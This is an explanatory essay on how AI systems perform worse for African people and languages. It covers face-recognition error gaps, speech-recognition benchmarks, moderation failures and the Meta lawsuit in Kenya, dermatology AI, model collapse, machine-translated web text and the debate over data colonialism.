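
Much of the public debate goes back to Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Gender Shades tested how well three companies' software guessed people's gender from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. The highest error rate among the three companies was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

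The European photographs were generally of better quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African members alone. They found a similar pattern, which makes photograph quality an unlikely explanation. They couldn't show that training data was the cause, because the companies hadn't published theirs. But the companies could evidently do better, since in a repeat audit published in 2019, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%.

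In 2019, NIST examined systems that recognise individuals rather than guess their gender. It found that false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. These gaps appeared in many, but not all, of the algorithms.

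False match rates can differ greatly between groups and still be low. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, reports that nearly all the rates were below 1%, except for people from Somalia. That is reassuring for software that compares one face with one passport, but less so for software that searches many faces. One algorithm had a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women. At that rate, comparing a Black woman's photograph with those of 180,000 others would produce about 180 false matches. Search systems need much stricter thresholds, which make false matches rarer for everyone but don't necessarily close the gap between groups.

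NIST's newer results, last updated in December 2025, come from searches of border photographs of about 350,000 people. In one example, searches for West African women produced false positives about 19 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for East Asian women produced them about 200 times as often.

Those two ratios partly reflect who was in the database, which held 27,994 women from Eastern Europe, 94,115 from East Asia and 10,675 from West Africa. If most false matches are between women from the same region, a West African woman had fewer people to be confused with. Dividing by the size of each group gives a rough false match rate per comparison, which is about 50 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women, and about 60 times as high for East Asian women. The small number of West Africans in the database therefore made the software look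 more accurate on them than it was.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that gaps in error rates matter more when both the database and the people searched for include the affected group. In an African city, nearly everybody in the database would belong to that group. Uganda's police, for example, began installing a $126 million network of street cameras with face recognition from the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. If the software confuses Ugandan faces as easily as some algorithms in NIST's tests confused East African ones, the problem would affect almost every search. The police could reduce false matches by choosing a threshold from tests on Ugandan faces, but the system would then miss more true matches. A threshold that a manufacturer had chosen using other people's faces would be less safe. Measuring how often the system is wrong requires a test with people whose identities are known,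 so counts of cameras or arrests aren't enough.

### What causes the gap for faces

NIST says that too few pictures of a group in the training data "can" cause more false matches. The best evidence is indirect. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* says that algorithms developed in the United States had more false positives for Asian than for White faces, but algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference. Asian developers presumably trained on more Asian faces, but they may also have tuned and tested their software on them, and nobody changed only the training data. Data scarcity is therefore a likely cause of more false matches for African faces, but NIST hasn't demonstrated this.

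Poor lighting mainly causes missed matches, in which a system fails to recognise two pictures of the same person. A camera that underexposes dark skin makes these more likely, and so does one that nobody has adjusted for a very tall or short traveller. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent. Better cameras would therefore help a Ghanaian traveller whom an airport gate doesn't recognise, but would do little for someone who wrongly appears on a list of suspects.

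The British results don't fit a simple shortage of Black faces either. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A shortage of Black women might explain that, but outsiders can't check unless Cognitec publishes its training data.

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were also using version 5.5 of the software when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec, which sells the software, told the publication that later versions had greatly reduced the bias. This is plausible, since another company's software has done better in British government tests. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on an Idemia algorithm, meant for a new national system, reports settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups.

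Police forces also had a way to reduce the bias in the old software but gave it up. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) cites internal documents showing that police chiefs ordered a higher match threshold after learning of the problem in September 2024. The change greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. By November 2025, forces hadn't reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

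Regardless of the training data, going back to a lower threshold was a choice about who would bear the errors. The police forces had a real interest in finding suspects, but some of the lost "leads" would have been wrong matches, and the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many.

All these British figures come from a small group of 401 volunteers, only 60 of whom were Black women. Most of the volunteers came from acting agencies and the rest from the police cadets. The photographs were mostly clear, unlike many security camera images. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the collection to test Corsight's live face recognition software. A difference as large as 9.9% against 0.1% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but finding no difference in a group this size is weaker evidence that none exists.

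### Why voice matters, and how to count its errors

For people who speak a language every day but don't write it, speech recognition may be more useful than a chatbot that reads and writes. *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen* (González Senosiain, 2026) reports that a speaker at a summit in Accra described language technology in Ghana as a voice problem, not a text problem. A farmer who speaks Twi but has never learned to read it can't use written answers in Twi.

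The same speaker compared Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which was trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, with a Ghanaian project that had 16 hours. Whisper's audio covers nearly a hundred languages, but even a hundredth of it would be more than 400 times what the Ghanaian project had. A language widely spoken in markets and on the radio may still have almost no usable data, because someone has to record the speech, get permission to use it and usually transcribe it.

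The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "the clinic opens at eight tomorrow morning" and the software writes "the clinic opens at eighty morning", it has replaced one word and left out another. That is two errors in seven words, or 29%, and the transcript has lost both the time and the day. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

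The character error rate counts errors in letters instead of words. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) report a word error rate of 78.8% and a character error rate of 30.5% for speech recognition in Yoruba. The error rate was 15.1% when they counted errors in features of pronunciation, such as whether a sound is nasal. They conclude that the word error rate misrepresents how much the software has learned, because one small mistake makes the whole word wrong.

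That is a correct diagnosis of the software and helps developers decide what to fix, but it is less relevant to users. Tone was the hardest feature for the models, and in Yoruba a change of tone can turn *ọkọ* (husband) into *ọkọ̀* (vehicle). A reader can sometimes recover the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but a program that acts on the transcript may not. Comparing languages by word error rate is also risky, because Zulu often expresses in one word what English expresses in several.

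### Current results for African speech

The widest recent comparison is by Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*. They ran 52 publicly available models on nearly 200,000 recordings in 39 African languages. The recordings came from six collections: Common Voice, Naija Voices, African Next Voices from Kenya and from South Africa, FLEURS, and ALFFA. They include conversation, broadcasts and people reading aloud. These are the median results across languages for five of the models:

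| Model | Word error rate | Character error rate | Seconds of audio processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR, largest language-model version | 34% | 9% | 7.5 |
| MMS (1b-all) | 52% | 16% | 304 |
| Omnilingual ASR, smallest fast version | 54% | 16% | 639 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 98% | 81% | 54 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 large | 124% | 88% | 24 |

A variant of the largest Omnilingual model had the lowest word error rate, 32%, which means it got about one word in three wrong in a typical language. That is too inaccurate for transcribing a prescription or a court statement, but it may be accurate enough to work out that a caller is asking about maize prices.

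Whisper was trained to transcribe Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, among others, but not Zulu, Igbo or most of the 39 languages. Its 98% median therefore mostly reflects languages it wasn't built for, and doesn't mean that it is useless throughout Africa. Meta's Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages. The difference between the two models' results is good evidence that language coverage matters, though the models also differ in design and size.

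The most accurate model is slow, even on the expensive graphics processor that Muchai and colleagues used for every test. A clinic with an ordinary computer would probably have to use a smaller model and accept about one wrong word in two. Several teams at the Accra summit were building offline systems because their users can't count on an internet connection. These systems can't send the audio to a large model elsewhere. So a rural user may get worse speech recognition than someone in Nairobi speaking the same language, for reasons unrelated to training data.

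Muchai and colleagues acknowledge that some published audio may also have been in the models' training data. If so, the best results overstate the models' performance on new audio.

African-accented English has a similar measurement problem to African languages. The main public ranking of speech recognisers uses tests that include audiobooks, TED talks and European Parliament speeches, but none that focus on African speakers. A high rank therefore doesn't show how well a model handles, for example, a Nigerian doctor's English. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) combines seven collections of African-accented speech, covering medical, legal and everyday conversation as well as noisy recordings and sentences full of names. It also cites a 2022 audit of speakers born in 171 countries, in which speech recognisers made the most errors on people from sub-Saharan Africa. The audit shows a gap, but it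 is too old to show how large the gap is now.

### Is it the data or the language?

The effect of data scarcity is easier to test for speech than for faces, because researchers can train the same model on different amounts of audio. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) did this with four models in 13 languages, using between 1 and 400 hours of transcribed speech. MMS and W2v-BERT did best with very small amounts, Whisper had an advantage with middling amounts, and XLS-R improved more as the hours increased. More data helps, but how much depends on the model and what it had already learned, so a team with ten hours of Luganda audio could lose a lot of accuracy by choosing the wrong model.

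Muchai and colleagues suggest that writing systems can matter more than the amount of data. Character error rates, averaged over all 52 models, were highest for Afroasiatic languages, which include Amharic and Tigrinya, both written in the Ethiopic script. Arabic had a rate above 90% despite having far more data than most of the other languages.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nineteen of the 52 models were trained only on English, so they write Latin letters for any language. They will get nearly every character of Amharic, which is written in Ethiopic script, wrong even if they recognize the sounds fairly well. In Luganda, which uses the Latin alphabet, they will get some letters right by chance. Muchai and colleagues repeated their statistical tests without the English-only models, and the differences between language families remained but became somewhat smaller. Many of the other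 models had probably been trained on little or no Ethiopic script either. Lack of training on a script is itself a lack of data, so the two explanations overlap. Comparing Amharic and Luganda only in models trained on similar amounts of both would better separate the explanations.

### Posts: removing the harmless and leaving the harmful

Moderation software also scores each post on how likely it is to break the rules, then uses a threshold to decide whether to remove the post, leave it up or send it to a person. In a language the software can't process, the score contains little information, and the platform has to rely on other signs, such as pictures and user complaints.

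*Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes how Bereket Tsegay moderated TikTok videos in Kenya. He spoke Amharic, but his queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. If nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, he usually left a video up. If many people had reported it, he took it down.

Under that rule, a politician's opponents can get a harmless video removed by reporting it together, while a call to violence can stay up if it looks like ordinary speech and only people who agree with it see it. Better software would help, and so would assigning Luo videos to moderators who speak Luo. Tsegay's account is at least as much evidence of a staffing problem as of a data problem, and moderators' working conditions make it harder to keep people who speak the right languages.

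Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts mostly about politics in Swahili, lost his TikTok account without explanation in February 2025 and later got it back. TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first three months of that year and 592,000 in the next three, and says automated systems made most of the removals. These totals don't show how many removals were mistakes. TikTok wouldn't say which African languages its software covers, so outsiders can't compare errors in Swahili with errors in English.

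Harmful posts also stay up. False claims that Ethiopian troops had seized Eritrea's Red Sea port spread widely on Facebook before fact-checkers debunked them, and fact-checkers have spent hours searching Amharic posts by hand. A model with perfect Amharic could still miss such a claim, because recognising it as false requires knowing what happened at the port.

Chamisa, who runs a company that builds moderation tools for African languages, blames moderation failures on training data that is mainly English. He cites a study in which language models handled only four African languages consistently, including Amharic and Swahili. But his clearest examples of failure involve those two languages, which suggests that staffing and company policy also contribute. A shortage of data could still be a cause, since moderation needs examples of local insults and threats as well as ordinary text. Platforms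 don't publish error rates by language, so the claim that scarce data causes these failures is mostly an assumption.

### The Kenyan case against Meta

The most serious claims concern Facebook posts during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region between 2020 and 2022. Gathimba (2026) recounts in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that a viral post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Users called him a snake, and some urged others to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

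His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. The other petitioners were Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser whom Facebook posts had also falsely accused, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research organisation. They argue that Meta's algorithms promoted hateful posts. They want a $2.4 billion restitution fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

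Meta argued that a Kenyan court couldn't hear the case because the company isn't registered in Kenya and Facebook's terms send disputes to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court disagreed, pointing to the centre in Nairobi that was reviewing Facebook posts when the case began. The court also decided that the case raised questions important enough for a bench of several judges, as Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) explains. Meta then asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025).

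Nineteen months later, the two sides were still arguing over what evidence the court should consider. A hearing on 12 November 2026 was to deal with Meta's objections to new material from the petitioners. The rulings so far establish that Kenyan judges may decide the case, but not that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the killing.

A shortage of Ethiopian-language data could have contributed, because software needs context to identify "snake" as a threat when it refers to a named Tigrayan. But Gathimba, in an opinion piece, mainly blames Meta's decisions. She writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, to protect its user engagement metrics. Ethiopian organisations that reported posts to Meta as trusted partners said it responded complacently, and one recalled staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth".

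If those accounts are accurate, people who understood the language had already found and reported harmful posts, and better training data wouldn't have changed how Meta responded to them. It could still have helped detect harmful posts that nobody reported. The question has become more urgent because the truce that ended the war has collapsed.

### Skin disease on darker skin

*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether more varied data would close the gap in a medical setting. The researchers collected 656 photographs of skin conditions from Stanford's clinics in California, with similar numbers of patients with light and dark skin. Laboratory tests of tissue had confirmed the diagnoses. Three existing programs judged which conditions were malignant.

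Each program's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen malignant case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would score 0.5. One program scored 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57 on the darkest, another 0.64 and 0.55, and the third 0.61 and 0.50. The third program therefore did no better than guessing on the darkest skin. Its mistakes could lead to a patient with cancer being sent home or to an unnecessary operation.

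When the researchers trained two of the programs further on some of the new photographs, the gap between light and dark skin closed. They couldn't retrain the program that had scored 0.64 and 0.55, because it was available only through an online interface. The retraining result is stronger evidence about the cause than any of the results for faces or moderation, because the researchers tested the effect of changing the data. The new photographs also had more reliable diagnoses than many training collections, so the result doesn't show that a shortage of dark-skin photographs was the only problem. Dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye also did worse on dark skin, so a dataset that relies on their opinions could contain more wrong labels for darker patients.

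The patients were all treated in California, and the result may not carry over to a clinic in Malawi, where the cameras, lighting and illnesses would be different. A program that has learned to spot skin cancer in dark skin still can't help much if most patients have scabies or fungal infections.

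## How outputs return as training data

When a skin-cancer program misses a tumour on dark skin, the clinic may record the patient as healthy. If developers train a new program on that clinic's records, the new program will learn the old one's mistake. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data later used to train it or its successor.

The classic formal example is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), in which Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled software that sends officers to districts according to the crimes officers have already found there. Their model is an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, red for one district and blue for the other. Each day the software draws a ball, puts it back and sends officers to the matching district. If they find a crime, they add a ball of the same colour. If the red district has even slightly more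 crime, its share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. If the two districts have equal crime, the split of patrols depends on what officers happened to find early on. The police can stop the loop by giving less weight to crimes found in districts they visit often. The model is simplified, so it doesn't show that patrols in any real city have followed this pattern.

AI systems trained on skewed data about African languages and people could skew later training data in three ways. Machine-made text and images can enter later datasets, people can adopt the associations of the systems they use, and speakers whom these systems serve badly can switch to English or stop using them, and so write less in their own language. For the skew to reinforce itself, the changed data must also make a later model more skewed. Researchers have shown this in laboratory experiments and mathematical models,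 but for African languages they have shown only some of the steps.

### Machine translation on Wikipedia and the wider web

Wikipedia matters more for small languages than for English because Bible and Wikipedia sites supply most of the web text that developers collect in many languages.

Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, looked up 150 general concepts in 20 language editions of Wikipedia. The Swahili edition had usable articles on 106 of them, while every other edition had at least 133. Of the 106 Swahili articles, 44 (41.5%) appeared to come from a bot or a translation tool, the highest rate of any edition. This count is rough because Chen identified bots by their usernames, and a fluent speaker may have corrected a tool's draft before publishing it. The rate for the whole edition could be lower, because an article on DNA or democracy is more likely to have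 an English original to translate than one on a Tanzanian town.

Wikipedia had mass-produced articles before chatbots existed. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that the Swedish edition and the edition in Cebuano, a Philippine language, contain millions of automatically generated pages. Newer tools write more fluently but make errors that are harder to spot. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that some AI translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and that editors restricted several contributors who were paid to produce the translations. An edition with few active editors would probably take longer to notice such errors.

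*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) sorted 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages into sets of translations of one another. The sentences came from Common Crawl snapshots of the web taken between 2017 and 2020. In the ten languages with the most data, the average sentence belonged to a set covering 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least.

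Translations in large sets were also worse. Sets of eight or more languages averaged 68.3 on an automatic quality score, compared with 74.5 for simple pairs, which suggests that software produced most of the translations in large sets. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the English sentences in pairs but 40.1% of those in the largest sets. When the researchers searched for 100 of these sentences online, most came from articles that took little effort to write, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. Somebody had apparently written the articles in English to earn advertising revenue, then translated them in bulk.

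Thompson and colleagues found that 57.1% of sentences with at least one translation had versions in three or more languages. This figure is not a share of all sentences on the web. The researchers couldn't calculate how much of the web is translated for the 36 languages with the least data.

The study is also weaker evidence for many African languages than it first appears. Bible verses have so many human translations that they form very large sets even without machine translation. Where scripture dominates a language's web text, a high average may mostly reflect missionaries' translations. The quality scores can't show whether it does, because they cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese.

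More recent figures don't fit the idea that AI text is overwhelming small languages first. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that language models had written or edited text on about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. But the 17.0% combines every language other than English, so the figure for Hausa could be much higher or lower. The estimate also leaves out pages that older translation software produced.

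AI-made charity pictures of African children could enter image collections in the same way, but how many have done so is unknown.

### Why rare material disappears first

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe model collapse, which can happen when each model learns from the previous model's output. Early on, the models lose rare material. Later, their output narrows until it barely resembles the original data.

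Chance alone can cause this, even if every model copies its data perfectly. Suppose a proverb makes up a share q of the sentences in a language, and a model generates M sentences. The probability that the proverb never appears is

(1 − q)^M

If the proverb makes up one sentence in a thousand and the model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that the proverb never appears. For a phrase that makes up one sentence in a hundred, the chance is about 0.004%. If the next model learns only from those 1,000 sentences, it can't recover a proverb missing from them. Real models also learn imperfectly, which can add errors in each generation.

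Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using English Wikipedia text. They trained it on the real text, had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on real text scored 34. Later models scored 20 to 28 points worse when the researchers kept none of the original data. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as long.

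This is a complete loop, but the conditions are artificial, because human-written web text remains available when a new model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that replacing real data with generated data leads towards collapse, but showed that adding generated data to the original real data avoids it. The result held for several sizes and types of model, including one that generates images. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a second remedy, which is to add new real data in every round. Developers of large models can do both, and their models have kept improving while AI text has spread, so a general collapse of English-language chatbots looks unlikely.

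Small languages might still be at risk. In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that collapse will reach these languages first, because generated text can easily outweigh a small stock of human writing. They expect AI to make text cheaper much faster than poorer communities can put human writing online. These communities would then have less AI text than English speakers, but it would make up a larger share of their online text.

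The argument is plausible, but the paper's test adds little to it. The test measured how well GPT-2, an English model from 2019, predicted sentences in several languages, then added generated sentences and measured how the scores changed. Scores changed most for Swedish and Polish, neither of which is clearly short of data. The test included no African language, and the paper gives two different figures for the number of generated sentences.

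Jarvis and colleagues also raise a good objection to their own position. People usually tell a chatbot which language to use, so the amount of Hausa it produces depends on how many people ask for it. Hausa is therefore unlikely to vanish from chatbots' output merely because it is rare in their training data. Variety within Hausa may be at greater risk, because few users would think to request features such as regional words and unusual spellings.

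### A toy model of a shrinking share

A toy model shows how much fresh human data can and can't protect a small group. The numbers are invented. Suppose a group supplies 10% of human data, and each model under-represents minorities, so that a share p in its training data becomes

g(p) = p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5)

in its output. For a choice between two options, this is the effect of lowering the temperature setting to two-thirds. If half of each new dataset is fresh human data and half is the previous model's output, the group's next share is

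0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × g(p)

The table compares this with two other policies. In one, each dataset contains only the previous model's output. In the other, developers keep all earlier data, including the original human data, and add an equally large batch of generated data each round.

| Round | Only generated data | Old data kept, no new human data | Half fresh human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
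| 1 | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |

If half the training data is fresh human data, the group's share settles near 5.7%, because the human half always contributes five percentage points and the generated half about 0.7. The group stays in the data but loses over 40% of its original share. A group that started at 40% would settle near 33%, losing less than a fifth of its share.

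Keeping old human data only slows the decline, because after ten rounds it makes up one-eleventh of the training data. This is consistent with the published results on accumulating data, which mainly concern a model's overall error. That error can stay low even as the model loses material from a small group.

The outcome depends heavily on setting the exponent to 1.5. With an exponent of 1, generation leaves the group's share unchanged, so it stays at 10% under all three policies. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion added little skew once they matched prompts to similar training captions, so the true exponent for that model may be close to 1. Developers can also sample a small group more often, which the toy model leaves out.

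### Finding the human text

Both remedies for collapse require developers to know which text people wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to score a dataset for contamination, makes this point about strategies that keep real data alongside generated data.

Machine translations in Swahili are hard to tell from human ones. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify if a person or a machine had translated a single sentence. Without examples to learn from, the models caught between 14% and 46% of the machine translations and correctly recognised 73–83% of the human ones.

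A filter this weak can make a dataset worse. Suppose a collection has 1,000 human sentences and 1,000 machine translations. At GPT-5's rates on one of the two Swahili test sets, the filter would throw out 250 human sentences and only 140 machine ones, raising the machine share from 50% to 53%. At Gemini's rates on the other set, it would throw out 460 machine sentences and lower the machine share to 41%, but it would also throw out 230 human sentences.

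Smaller models trained for the task did much better on the kinds of text they had seen, but often missed translations produced by unfamiliar software or about unfamiliar subjects. Passages of several sentences were usually easier to classify than single sentences. Better translations were harder to detect, so the problem may grow as translation improves.

Detection errors also affect writers. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The writer denies using AI. A developer who used such a tool to filter a dataset would probably remove some human writing without hearing from the people who wrote it.

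Developers can avoid having to detect machine-generated text by using text from before chatbots became common. This works well for English, which has decades of archived pages, but less well for a language whose speakers are only now beginning to publish online, because most of its text will appear when anyone can generate more with a chatbot.

### When people adopt a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people learn a bias from a machine that learned it from other people. Fifty participants looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers trained image-recognition software on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for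 65.3% of new groups.

A second set of participants then did the task with the software. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the software's answer, and could change their own. When the two disagreed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also shifted, from 49.9% "more sad" before working with the software to 56.3% while working with it. That is a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards. By the last block of trials, the figure was 61.4%.

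When people replaced the software at every stage, the bias didn't grow, partly because the software amplified a slight lean in inconsistent answers and people didn't. Participants who thought the software was another person also picked up less of its bias. Working with accurate software improved people's judgements, so the danger comes from biased systems rather than from taking advice from machines.

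The experiment shows bias passing from people to software and back to people. It doesn't show the cycle repeating, because the researchers didn't train new software on the second group's more biased answers. Judging sad faces is also very different from judging Kikuyu job applicants. Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, in which people searched for pictures of occupations, is closer to stereotyping, and it also found that biased images strengthened people's associations.

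*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments by Wilson, Sim and colleagues that come closer to an allocative harm. Participants copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. An employer who checks a chatbot's shortlist may therefore notice bias only when it is obvious.

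Marin-Llobet and colleagues also claim that such decisions end up in training data, making each new model more biased than the last. They offer no study that traces a bias through this whole cycle. Some newer models do endorse more stereotypes than their predecessors. In the SAFARI tests, for example, Gemini 3 Pro endorsed more than Gemini 2.5. But developers change many things between versions, so feedback is only one possible cause.

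People may pick up a system's writing style as well as its judgements. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write on cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. If the same happens in Lagos or Nairobi, African English on the web will become less distinctive even when people write every post themselves. Both the extension to Africa and any effect on later models are guesses.

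### When speakers switch language

Nigerians who speak both Yoruba and English have good reasons to use English with a chatbot. Most models answer more accurately in English, and a Yoruba answer can cost nearly twice as much to generate. If enough people switch to English, companies will collect fewer Yoruba conversations and have less material for improving their models in Yoruba. People whose Swahili posts are wrongly removed by moderation might also post in English or stop posting.

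There is little evidence for this loop. The gap in quality and cost is well documented and gives people an incentive to switch languages, but it doesn't show how many do, or whether they then write less Yoruba elsewhere. Other pressures against writing in African languages are older and probably stronger. For example, a Senegalese student taught only in French may never have learned to write Wolof.

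Technology may also draw people towards African languages, rather than only pushing speakers towards English. Arab News' *Africa’s mother tongues are finding new life* (2026) reports that more young Africans and members of the diaspora are learning indigenous languages with help from technology. Its examples include a Yoruba-language game show in Nigeria. The article doesn't establish how large this trend is, and people learning a language may not publish much in it.

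Researchers could test this directly by giving some bilingual phone users a keyboard and chatbot that work well in Hausa, giving others the usual tools, and comparing how much Hausa each group writes over the following year. The results could differ between languages. The strongest chatbots now answer factual questions in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba almost as well as in English, so their users have less reason to switch to English than they did two years ago. Speakers of languages that no chatbot handles well still have to switch to another language to get good answers.

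## Who owns the data, does the labelling and sets the standards

When Yoruba speakers use a chatbot in English because it works better, the company behind it sees less demand for Yoruba. This is part of a broader claim, that skewed data reinforces existing power. The claim is easier to test as four steps:

1. Wealth and colonial language policy influence which languages people publish in.
2. The amount of published material influences how well models handle each language.
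3. Languages that models handle well bring in more users and revenue.
4. Companies spend that revenue on collecting more data in the same languages.

If only steps 1 and 2 hold, AI reproduces an existing inequality in new products. The inequality reinforces itself through the market only if steps 3 and 4 also hold.

### How well the evidence supports each step

In *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI*, Ajao (2026) argues that colonial language policy influenced which languages people later standardised, archived and digitised. Ajao doesn't test this argument, but the small share of African-language text in today's collections is consistent with it. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, 53 of Wikipedia's 341 active languages are African. Those 53 languages together have under 5% of the articles, while German alone has 4.6%. In FineWeb2, which excludes English, 13.3%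 of the documents are in Russian and under 0.5% are in African languages.

State support may help explain why some African languages have more text than others. *The African Languages Lab* collected almost as much text in Afrikaans (2.30 billion tokens) as in Yoruba (2.36 billion), although Yoruba has far more speakers. Afrikaans was an official language of the apartheid state and had its own schools, universities and publishers. Amharic, long the language of the Ethiopian state, had 2.94 billion tokens. But Afrikaans speakers were also richer than most Africans, so these totals can't separate the effect of language policy from that of wealth.

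History doesn't determine how much data a language has, either. The same project found only 121 million tokens of text in Luganda, a major language of Uganda, but 1,728 hours of recorded speech, more than it found for Swahili. Large recording projects and broadcast archives can evidently make up for a shortage of text.

The effect of data on model quality has the strongest evidence, because researchers can change the data and measure the result. Retraining two dermatology programs on more varied photographs closed the performance gap between skin colours. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's MMS speech recogniser on less than eight hours of Xhosa speech, and its word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the true improvement could be larger or smaller.

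It is much less certain that better models bring in more revenue. A Nigerian who gives up on Yoruba and uses English may still pay the same company. The company then loses no money, but it has less evidence that people want Yoruba. Testing the link between better models and revenue would require revenue figures by language from before and after a model improved, which companies have little reason to publish.

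The claim that companies decide whose data to collect next based on revenue is the weakest step in the argument, because it has clear exceptions. Meta built speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, many with too few speakers to earn it much. Governments and charities also pay for data that no company would buy. Revenue may still determine where most of the money goes, but outsiders can't check this without seeing companies' data budgets. There is therefore much stronger evidence that AI inherits old inequalities than that the market widens them.

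### Is it colonialism?

Several writers describe this inequality as a form of colonialism, but they mean different things by it. Couldry and Mejias propose the most general theory in *Data colonialism* (2018), one that covers phone users in London as well as in Kenya. They argue in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) that turning social life into data is a new way of acquiring "territory" and resources for profit. The methods and scale differ from those of historical colonialism, they say, but the underlying drive is the same.

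The breadth of the term "data colonialism" is a weakness. *Critiques of Data Colonialism* questions whether the concept blurs the difference between Western consumers and people who do data work in former colonies. *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* objects that the theory treats colonialism as having a fixed essence and overlooks its material history. Orit Halpern, in a commentary on related work, accepts that colonial ways of thinking still influence data systems, though not always directly. She recommends tracing particular colonial institutions and archives instead of comparing old empires with modern platforms.

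A theory of extraction also fits African languages awkwardly, since the usual complaint is that companies have collected too little data in them. The effect of colonial schooling on what people write today is a better example of the specific historical connection that Halpern asks for.

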